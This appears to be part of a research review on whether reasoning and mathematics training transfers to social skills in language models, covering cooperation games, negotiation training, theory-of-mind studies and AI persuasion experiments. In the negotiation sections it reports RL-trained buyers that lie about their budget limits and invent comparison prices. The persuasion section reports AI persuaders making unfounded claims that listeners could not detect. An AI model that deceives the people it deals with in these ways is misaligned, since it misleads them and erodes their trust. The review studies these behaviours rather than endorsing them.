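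Jung and colleagues then added one sentence reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B's difference between generous and extortionate partners rose from +0.53 to +0.80, with no change to its weights or the payoffs. The model could evidently take later rounds into account but often didn't without the reminder. The same sentence did not help the instruction-tuned model they tried it on.

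### DeepSeekMath before and after reinforcement learning

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test we found of how training on mathematics affects cooperation. The team, a different one from the team that trained a buyer to haggle, compared successive versions of models from seven families. One was DeepSeekMath-7B, a small family that DeepSeek built for mathematics and trained with GRPO in its last stage.

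Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. Their instructions were to maximize their long-run points, and the stated chance of another round was 99%. This setup follows earlier work such as *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.), which compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation. With a 99% chance of another round, contributing is worthwhile in all of the public goods games if the other players would stop contributing after a defection.

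The table shows how often the DeepSeekMath models cooperated, in percent, when they could see up to 40 past rounds. These are averages over four payoff settings. The last column gives the largest standard deviation between repeated runs at any stage and setting:

| Game | Base | Instruction-tuned | After reinforcement learning | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 99 | 36 | 4 | 9.0 |
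| Shared resource | 91 | 59 | 22 | 4.2 |
| Donation dilemma | 96 | 9 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Volunteering | 97 | 41 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Joint project | 99 | 82 | 75 | 18.1 |

In the public goods game, cooperation fell by 63 points after instruction tuning and another 32 after reinforcement learning. Chance differences between runs cannot explain the second fall, since its 95% confidence interval is roughly 22 to 44 points even at the noisiest payoff setting. But the confidence intervals reflect only variation across repeated games between the same models, so we can't infer from them whether another round of mathematics training on a different model would have the same effect.

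The first fall is harder to interpret because the base model cooperated nearly all the time in almost every game, whatever the payoffs. In a three-player game that needs only one volunteer, it volunteered 97% of the time, even though extra volunteers lower their own payoff without helping anyone. This looks more like a habit of choosing one option than a considered preference for cooperation.

Reinforcement learning had its smallest effects in the donation dilemma, where cooperation was already rare, and in the joint project. Joining the project is the best choice if enough others join, so selfish players have a reason to cooperate. The fall in joining from 82% to 75% is well within the variation between runs. This pattern fits a model that has become more responsive to its own payoff rather than one that has lost the ability to play.

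That explanation doesn't fully account for the results of the volunteering game. In this game, every player receives a benefit if anyone volunteers, but volunteers bear a cost. When the cost was only one-eighth of the benefit, the reinforcement-trained model volunteered 16.5% of the time. With three players, at least half of all rounds therefore had no volunteer, and everyone got nothing. Even a purely selfish player who expected this should have volunteered, since volunteering guaranteed seven-eighths of the benefit. Each copy may have been waiting for another to volunteer, but over 200 rounds this was a bad strategy for all of them.

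Memory explains only a small part of the difference between the last two stages. Across six games, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 5.6 points in the instruction-tuned model and 9.7 in the reinforcement-trained one. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse. It may occur because a model that stops cooperating after a defection gives its partners a reason to stop too, and the models continue to see those defections in the record.

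The final stage did not have the same effect in the other families, most of which used human preferences for it. Across all seven families, it lowered public goods contributions by an average of only 0.8 points, and in the Zephyr family contributions rose from about 54% to 89%. The content of the training is therefore a plausible reason for DeepSeekMath's fall, although the study identifies only the training method, not the questions or rewards that DeepSeek used.

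### A second mathematics test gives a different answer

The same paper includes a case study that is at least as close to a controlled training experiment. It follows NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-8B through seven stages, including separate rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and on code. The table shows average cooperation over the same five games, and how much cooperation fell between the most and least favorable payoff settings. The repeated games again showed up to 40 past rounds, and the ± figures are standard deviations between runs:

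| Latest training stage | One-shot games (%) | Repeated games (%) | Fall as payoffs worsen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 55.4 | 46.0 ± 3.0 | 5.3 ± 4.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.9 | 45.5 ± 1.6 | 12.1 ± 4.0 |
| Human preferences | 55.9 | 38.6 ± 3.3 | 12.6 ± 6.7 |
| Following instructions | 67.1 | 53.1 ± 2.9 | 0.8 ± 6.0 |
| Mathematics | 65.8 | 54.2 ± 2.6 | 6.8 ± 9.6 |
| Code | 61.4 | 53.4 ± 4.7 | 12.6 ± 3.7 |
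| Software repair | 62.4 | 52.0 ± 3.2 | 12.8 ± 4.7 |

Training on mathematics raised cooperation in repeated games by 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +5. Training on code also had little effect on cooperation in repeated games, but it lowered cooperation in one-shot games by about 4 points. Training the model to follow instructions had the largest effect in repeated games, raising cooperation by 14.5 points.

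The last column is weak evidence of better calculation. After the mathematics and code rounds, cooperation depended more on the payoffs, even though its average level hardly changed. But the model had been about as sensitive to payoffs before the instruction-following round, so the later training may have restored an ability rather than added one. The estimates are also noisy.

Nemotron's earlier fine-tuning already included reasoning and code, which may be why further training on mathematics changed so little. DeepSeekMath is an older model with a much simpler training history. Still, the Nemotron result shows that rewarding correct mathematics answers does not necessarily make a model less cooperative.

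### Poorer skill, better calculation or a changed disposition

The dictator game helps to separate these explanations because it requires almost no calculation. One player divides some money with another, who has no say, so the way to keep the most is obvious. Li and Shirado found that every reasoning version gave away less:

| Model family | Share given without reasoning | Share given with reasoning |
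|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 50% | 42% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 41% | 32% |

The lower shares are best explained by a change in the models' inclinations, at least while reasoning, since GPT-4o could surely work out that it could keep everything without a long chain of thought. The reasoning versions still gave away more than a quarter on average, so none became purely selfish.

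Better calculation probably explains some of the fall in cooperation in one-round dilemmas, where defecting earns a higher payoff. It is a poor explanation for low cooperation in long games when the model ignores the future, as Qwen3-8B did, because that is a failure of strategy, although a single sentence could partly correct it. General social incompetence is the least convincing explanation, because the reasoning models in SODE distinguished between partners better than the instruction-tuned ones, and o1 cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o.

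A model can also cooperate often without playing strategically. Liu and colleagues gave the models identical records of past play in the public goods game, then told them either that the round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. A strategic player should contribute less in the last round, because contributing can no longer encourage others to do the same. Averaged over all stages and families, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in the last round and 73.2% when another round was almost certain.

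## Training on social tasks directly

Some researchers have trained language models directly on social tasks instead of mathematics, using a program to score the results. Their experiments also provide indirect evidence about technical training. A large reasoning model has already been trained extensively on mathematics and code. If a much smaller model overtakes it at bargaining after brief training in it, then the technical training did not give the large model that bargaining skill in a form it could use.

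One objection is that the small model may have learned the quirks of the test environment, such as one seller's weaknesses, rather than how to bargain in general. Another is that the large model may already have been able to bargain hard and needed only an instruction to do so.

Even if both objections fail, the argument shows only that technical training did not supply all the skill that social tasks require. Suppose training on mathematics had raised a model's share of the surplus from 0.2 to 0.4. The model would still do worse than one that had reached 0.8 by practising negotiation, but training on mathematics would have doubled its share.

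### A buyer rewarded for low prices

Liu and colleagues, the team that rewarded a buyer for its share of the surplus, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Another copy of the same model played the seller. Over 60 training steps, the buyer went through about 31,000 negotiations over 802 products, with at most six messages from the buyer in each. Its behaviour changed in four phases:

| Training steps | Buyer's opening offer | Result |
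|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fell sharply, from close to its budget | Better prices |
| 12–20 | Reached a first low point | The seller kept refusing, and deals became rarer |
| 20–30 | Rose slightly and steadied | Deals recovered |
| 30–60 | Fell again | Prices improved further, with deals in about 90% of cases |

Liu and colleagues think the buyer learned to persuade in the last phase, because it was again opening very low but no longer losing deals. In the example they print, though, the buyer probably succeeded because of its low opening and a false claim about its limit. A bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24 is listed at $70, and the buyer has $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then said that $56 was its maximum and paid that. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said that it could go no higher. It argued that money was tight and that $25 was fair. The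 seller accepted $30, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

The researchers then compared the trained buyer with much larger models on 128 new products:

| Buyer | Score | Deals reached | Share of surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 0.35 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 0.37 |
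| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0.32 | 92% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.26 | 86% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 30B, before training | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 |

The trained buyer scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. It closed about as many deals, so its whole advantage came from better prices.

The table also compares GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, both closed more deals but got almost the same share of the surplus per deal. The prompt asked every model to write a thought before speaking, so this compares long reasoning with short. A smaller Qwen model offered more than its budget in 25% of negotiations with reasoning off and 6% with it on. Longer reasoning seems to have helped these models stay within their limits and reach agreement, but not negotiate a better price.

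### A familiar seller, or a missing instruction?

The first objection has some merit here, because the buyer had practised against the same model that played the seller in the main test. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, a seller it had never faced. The trained buyer scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 when it played the buyer.

Those two scores look slightly too high. The trained buyer closed only 75% of its deals against this seller, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. If 0.41 was its average share per deal, as the paper also states, its score should have been about 0.31. The same correction lowers GPT-5.4's score to 0.17. The trained buyer still leads by a wide margin, but its lead is less than half of what it was against the familiar seller. Evidently, only part of what it learned carried over to this seller.

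The researchers also told the original seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. The trained buyer did best each time. Against the stubborn seller, it closed 40% of deals, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. These tests are weaker than they look because the seller was still the model the buyer had trained against, with only a paragraph added to its instructions.

The missing-instruction objection is weaker in its simplest form, because the prompt told every buyer to spend as little as possible, not merely to stay within budget, and GPT-5.4 still left most of the surplus to the seller. But the prompt did not explain how to get a low price, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether adding a sentence such as "Open far below your budget and never reveal it" would close the gap. Stronger instructions did help GPT-5.4 in Microsoft's marketplace, though not nearly enough to reach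 an even split.

Another experiment suggests that much of the problem is habit. A team at Microsoft Research trained an even smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, using a method called SocialRL. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports that, before this training, the model revealed its spending limit or said it had a fixed budget in 62% of its opening messages when buying, and its first offer averaged 96% of the limit. After training, it almost never revealed the limit, and its first offer averaged 36% of it. Withholding a number takes little strategic insight. The researchers attribute the original behaviour to the usual training of assistants, which rewards openness and agreement, and their explanation fits this behaviour well.

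The training also taught the model to bluff. When buying second-hand goods, it began to cite the prices of similar items, although nobody had given it any such prices.

### Does the small model really overtake?

The SocialRL team trained one copy of its model for each of six kinds of negotiation, with a reward between 0 and 1 for the final deal. The table compares these specialists with larger models that had no training on the six environments, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows:

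| Environment | What the two sides settle | Before training | Specialist | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | Shares of food, water and firewood | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | Price of a second-hand item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | Five terms of a job offer | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
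| Calendar | Time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | Price of a purchase | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

According to the abstract, training closed 73% to 122% of the gap to frontier models in the negotiation games, but the percentage depends on which frontier model is used for comparison. Against GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the table, the specialists closed 33% of the gap in CaSiNo, 104% in Job Interview and 72% on average.

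GPT-5.5's lead complicates the argument from small models. It is a general-purpose model, yet it did better than five of the six specialists on their own tasks, and much better than GPT-5.2. Its technical training could be part of the reason, but so could its size or undisclosed practice at negotiation.

The scores also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-4.1 got almost none of the surplus as a buyer in Microsoft's earlier benchmark, but it scored 0.804 in Marketplace, the team's adaptation of that benchmark. A small model overtaking a large one in a single environment is therefore weak evidence about bargaining in general. Liu and colleagues' study provides better evidence, because their buyer kept a lead against a seller it had not faced in training.

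### Rewarding the win or the inference

Price bargaining suits this kind of training because the reward depends fairly directly on what the model did. Hidden-role games are harder to train on. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first gave a model a reward of 1 when its side won and 0 when it lost. The model learned as one player while fixed language models played the others.

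Training directly on social games did not work reliably. In Werewolf, the win rate reached 88% during training but finished at 38%. In Avalon, it rose from 23% to 39% but averaged only 25%. The best result came in Secret Hitler, where the learner's side won about 61% of games on average. In that game, elections and policies leave a public record of what each player has supported. A single result at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which remark or vote mattered.

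The researchers had more success when they rewarded the model for working out who was on which side. It read a record of a game and named each player's hidden team, or picked out the werewolves:

| Model | Avalon, before | Avalon, after | Werewolf, before | Werewolf, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 71% | 47% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 70% | 33% | 44% |
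| GLM-4-9B | 58% | 69% | 29% | 50% |

A model could score 60% in a five-player game of Avalon with two evil players by calling everybody good, so most of the Avalon gains are more modest than they look. Qwen2.5-7B's gains in Werewolf are more convincing because they were largest when it had the most evidence. Training raised its score for identifying the werewolves from 0.42 to 0.53 when it had seen one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when it had seen three.

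Zhang and colleagues also report that models learned to sway votes when rewarded specifically for doing so, and that combining the two kinds of reward improved play in full games. The work is preliminary, and they describe one of the preprint's training curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

If training a model to win Werewolf does not reliably make it a better player, there is little reason to expect training on mathematics to improve its overall play. Mathematics training is still more likely to help with inferring roles from votes and mission results.

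### Two answers on theory of mind

Two studies used reinforcement learning to train the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on belief questions and reached opposite conclusions. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reported large gains that did not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Zhong, Lai and colleagues reported in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) that the model improved on two sets of questions it had not practised.

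| | 2025 study | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, in seven combinations | OpenToM |
| Gain on practised questions | FANToM: 27.0% to 91.5% | OpenToM: 46.4% to 89.1% |
| Unseen test | OpenToM: 59.2% to between 56.9% and 61.8% | ToMATO: 67.5% to 70.4% |
| Another unseen test | FANToM with list answers: 43.0% to between 40.9% and 45.9% | ExploreToM: 62.0% to 71.0% |

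The 2025 study's starting scores are those of the untrained model prompted to reason step by step, which is a demanding baseline. Without that prompt, the untrained model scored 55.3% on OpenToM, and every trained version would have seemed to improve.

Much of the conflict comes from the training data. Zhong and colleagues checked eight sets of theory-of-mind questions for shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer without considering what the characters believe. They found shortcuts in four sets, including all three that the 2025 study used for training. In HiToM, the answer is usually wherever the object was when the first character named in the question left the room. This rule alone correctly answers 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

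A shortcut like this explains the strangest result in the 2025 study. After training on HiToM questions of the first three orders, the model scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Fourth-order questions have the longest chains of belief, so they should be the hardest unless the model was ignoring most of the chain.

Zhong and colleagues also reproduced the failure by training the same model on ExploreToM, another of the sets with shortcuts. Its ExploreToM score rose above 94%, but its HiToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

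Their evidence for transfer is weaker. The larger of the two gains, 9 points, was on ExploreToM, which their own check had marked as unreliable. The gain on ToMATO, which passed the check, was only 2.9 points, compared with 43 points on the practised questions. Both studies suggest that a small model learns the questions it practises very well but transfers little of that skill to others. Cleaner data increased the transfer from almost none to a small amount.

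The training method also mattered. When Zhong and colleagues trained a copy of the model to reproduce the correct answers directly, its ToMATO score fell by 10.7 points. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern with mathematics.

Transfer was greater within a single set of questions. Training on only first-order OpenToM questions raised a model's score on the second-order ones from 45.7% to 74.3%. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach the model to follow a longer chain of beliefs, at least in familiar kinds of stories.

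Answering questions about other people is also different from dealing with them. The SocialRL team measured how well its models inferred what the other side wanted and how well they predicted its next move. Only the accuracy of the predictions was related to better deals. Writing out inferences and predictions helped the 4-billion-parameter model only after it was trained to do so. Asking the untrained model to write them out lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it to imitate GPT-5.2's negotiations raised the score to 0.500 when the examples contained only the moves, and to 0.546 when they also included the written inferences and predictions.

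### From one negotiation to another

The SocialRL team also tested each of its six specialists in the other five environments. This is the most detailed evidence on how far one social skill carries over to another. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in points out of 100. Each row is a specialist, and bold type marks the environment it trained in:

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
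|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | **+7.3** | +1.5 | −3.6 | +0.2 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| CaSiNo | +1.4 | **+2.7** | −0.9 | −1.6 | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Craigslist | −1.9 | +1.8 | **+26.5** | −3.2 | −3.5 | +31.7 |
| Job Interview | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.0 | **+11.5** | +7.2 | −1.3 |
| Calendar | +2.4 | −0.2 | −15.1 | −16.8 | **+23.9** | −0.2 |
| Marketplace | −2.5 | −1.2 | +18.4 | −10.8 | −3.3 | **+66.4** |

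Changes of a point or two are within the variation between test runs. The two large gains outside the bold cells are between Craigslist and Marketplace, which both involve haggling over one price. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, a bigger gain than on Craigslist itself.

Most of that gain probably came from imitation. The untrained model opened below its own target price in only 3% of Craigslist negotiations, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to strengthen, and it failed when the team tried it alone. They therefore first had the model imitate examples of haggling. A version that had only done this already scored 0.444 in Marketplace, which accounts for 85% of the improvement. (Liu and colleagues' larger model discovered low opening offers without any examples to copy.)

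Training on Calendar lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. One possible reason is that the Calendar specialist learned to turn down inconvenient meetings, and a model that refuses too readily elsewhere gets no deal and scores zero. The damage is avoidable, though. When the team trained one model on all six environments in turn, it averaged 0.627 with Calendar first and 0.562 in an order that put Calendar last.

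On average, a specialist gained 23 points in its own environment and 0.4 points in the others. Without the two price-haggling pairs, the average change in the other environments was a loss of 1.3 points. All six tasks involve a conversation with somebody who wants something different, which a mathematics problem does not. If practice at arranging meetings makes a model worse at negotiating a job offer, it would be surprising for practice at algebra to make it better at negotiation in general.

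This comparison may understate how well training on mathematics transfers to other tasks. The specialists were small models with narrow training, and they may have learned tactics that suited only one environment. Mathematics problems are more varied, and in Huan and colleagues' experiment, training on them alone also improved performance in code and science.

But the two kinds of training changed the length of models' reasoning in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew to thousands of tokens as it learned mathematics. In the four SocialRL environments where the team compared lengths, the trained negotiators wrote less in total per turn than the untrained model but sent longer messages to the other side, so their private reasoning became shorter. Long private reasoning is the most general thing a model learns from mathematics, yet these negotiators got better deals while doing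 less of it.

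## The argument that AI progress is jagged

Weak transfer from mathematics would not prove the jagged-progress hypothesis, because social skill could still keep pace with mathematical skill for other reasons. "Jagged" did not originally refer to progress.

### How the word changed its meaning

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues about an experiment with management consultants. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. In an exercise on developing and marketing a product, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

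The other exercise was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a crucial hint, and many consultants trusted it anyway.

The frontier was jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. It did not separate technical work from social work, since GPT-4 helped with the product exercise, which included persuasion.

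In a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to 25 July 2024, when Karpathy used it for the odd fact that models could solve complex mathematics problems but still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have seen it before. In April 2025, Mollick called the models o3 and Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), meaning that they were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough in others that people still had to work out where to trust them.

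These statements all compare AI with people at one moment. Karpathy's later post on verifiability argues that AI improves faster at tasks whose results an automatic process can check, because a model can practise them. He considers this the best guide to which jobs computers will take over now, whereas in the 1980s the best guide was whether somebody could write down the rules. Other skills have to come from generalization or from imitation, which he considers a weaker method.

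### Levels, rates and transfer

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, discusses levels and growth separately, and the argument about training adds a claim about transfer. The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but any one of them can be true without the others. Imagine three developers, each of which trains a model for a year. The scores are on a scale where 100 is a human expert in that skill:

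| Developer | Technical skill | Social skill | Social skill if it had skipped the technical training | What is jagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 90 | 40 → 50 | 40 | Levels |
| B | 40 → 70 | 60 → 70 | 60 | Rates of progress |
| C | 50 → 70 | 50 → 70 | 70 | Transfer |

Developer A's model is much better at technical work than at social work, but both skills improved by 10 points, and all of the social gain came from the technical training. Developer B's model improved three times as fast at technical work as at social work and ended the year equally good at both. Developer C's model appears equally good at both throughout, but all of its social gain came from separate social training.

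A striking failure therefore shows only how well a model does a task at one point in time. Toner recounts how Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its employees. Claude was lukewarm about an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. That is terrible bargaining, but it doesn't show whether Claude's bargaining was improving more slowly than its coding.

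Rates of progress are harder to compare than levels of skill because the comparison requires measuring both skills on a common scale. There is no obvious way to tell whether scoring 20 more points on a mathematics competition is faster progress than winning 20 more percentage points of the surplus in a negotiation.

### Why social skill might lag

The argument for a lag goes like this:

1. Recent gains in AI come mainly from training on tasks that a program can check.
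2. These gains carry over only weakly to social and strategic tasks.
3. Nothing else raises social and strategic skill as fast.
4. Therefore social and strategic skill will lag.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only if all of them hold. Developer C's technical training did not improve its model's social skill, which still kept up.

The claim about where recent gains come from is fairly safe. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes verifiable-reward training as the major new stage that developers added in 2025 to pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This kind of training greatly improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics.

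The evidence for jagged progress has a selection effect, though. Researchers measure progress mainly with benchmarks, which, like reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, need answers that are easy to score. If models had improved as much at calming an angry customer as at mathematics and code, benchmark results would probably not show it. Developers could also train models on the many social tasks that are checkable, so the argument supports a lag in social skill only as long as they mostly choose technical tasks.

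### Benchmark scores that rise together

The best reason to doubt that transfer is weak is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this to combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve, which depends on how hard the benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

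expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. Epoch fits all the curves and model capabilities together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines an index built from 39 benchmarks and finds that a single capability number predicts the scores well, which it would not do if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. A principal component analysis of the same data supports this. The first component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores, accounts for about half of the variation. The 12 benchmarks that make up most of this component all have positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath,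 a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA's science questions.

Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only slightly lower for pairs in different categories (0.68) than for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79). One passage of Epoch's page swaps these two figures and gives the number of benchmarks as 15.

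Scores in different subjects would rise together if training in one improved the others, but also if a developer worked on each subject separately. If a company released a model every year and each time bought enough new training data to add 10 points in mathematics and 10 in negotiation, the two scores would correlate perfectly even though neither kind of training had helped the other.

Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines performance on all the tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for each skill separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still lists the reason for the correlations as an open question.

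The second component of Epoch's analysis is possible evidence for the contingent world. Models that rank high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the top five are all Claude models, while the bottom five are all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not excel at advanced mathematics without similar investment in it. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch treats it as weak evidence. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, somewhat stronger evidence.

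Comparing models of very different ages also inflates the correlations between tests. Models ranging from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will rank in nearly the same order on almost any test, because the newer ones had far more training of every kind. When all the models are recent, their rankings can differ more from test to test. The leading models in Game Arena, which came from roughly the same period, ranked quite differently in chess, poker and Werewolf.

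The index also measures very little social skill. Epoch's tables of the heaviest weights on the two components list 18 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science, programming, computer use and video. None of them is mainly a test of bargaining, bluffing, detecting lies or inferring beliefs. This is partly because every benchmark in the index needs a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out those that use Elo ratings, the usual way to score contests between models. That rule excludes many of the tests in which one model tries to outwit another.

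Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for social skill. A version for social skill would not show whether it lags behind other skills, because Epoch rescales each version to match the general index, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. Two subjects could therefore improve at very different rates and still have similar-looking curves.

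So the correlations are good evidence that technical abilities rise together, but almost no evidence about whether social ability rises with them. Epoch suggests telling the two worlds apart with a benchmark of an unusual task that models have not trained on. Social games are a reasonable candidate, although outsiders can't tell which games developers have already used for training. The nearest existing result is from SocialGym, which compared only ten models and found that general benchmark scores correlated with success in hidden-role games but not in economic ones.

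### Other routes to social skill

The claim that nothing else raises social skill as fast looks like the weakest premise. Short training on negotiation itself has already brought small models level with some much larger ones. A large developer could do the same with its best model, and developers that buy practice environments for whole industries may already be doing so.

Persuasion is even harder to reconcile with the premise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

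In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Most conversations were short, with a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. The listeners were not told which kind of partner they had. The researchers subtracted the change they saw in a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the remaining effect in points:

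| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament started with 1,154 people. All the human debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on which group the person came from.

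The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

### Reading people, or typing faster

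Limiting the AI's message length and speed reduced its lead over the debaters much more than coaching them did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

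The number of factual claims per conversation fell at the same time, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, that number explained 89% of the variation in average effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners could barely tell which partners had made things up.

So the AI won mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, which is not quite what people usually mean by social skill. It had instructions to do this because earlier work had found it the most effective strategy. But even when slowed down, the AI tied on persuasiveness with champion debaters who by then had spent about 16 hours researching the topics.

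The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results contradict the claim that AI lags behind people at every social skill. They do not show that persuasion is improving as fast as mathematics, because the study did not compare a series of older and newer models under the same conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI was on average no more persuasive than people and could not match professional debaters, so AI has evidently become considerably more persuasive.

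The study also doesn't show whether reasoning training contributed to that progress. The AI persuaders were two versions of Claude Opus, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model was tested both before and after training on mathematics, and ChatGPT-4o is not a reasoning model. Replies in under a second left little time for a long chain of thought, so the models probably relied on knowledge and writing speed. That knowledge could have come from pretraining, though reasoning training may also have improved these quick answers.

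Persuasion can also be trained in principle, using the change in a listener's rating as the reward. The difficulty is the number of attempts needed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned mathematics from about 5.3 million answers. The same number of conversations with paid listeners would cost about £15 million at this study's rate of 14 minutes each and £12 an hour. That is far more than it costs to check mathematical answers, but a large AI company could afford it. Simulated listeners would be much cheaper, though a model might learn to persuade only them.

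Hackenburg and colleagues published their data but only 24 example conversations, partly out of concern that transcripts labelled with how well they persuaded people could be used to train more persuasive models.

### Obstacles that training scores don't remove

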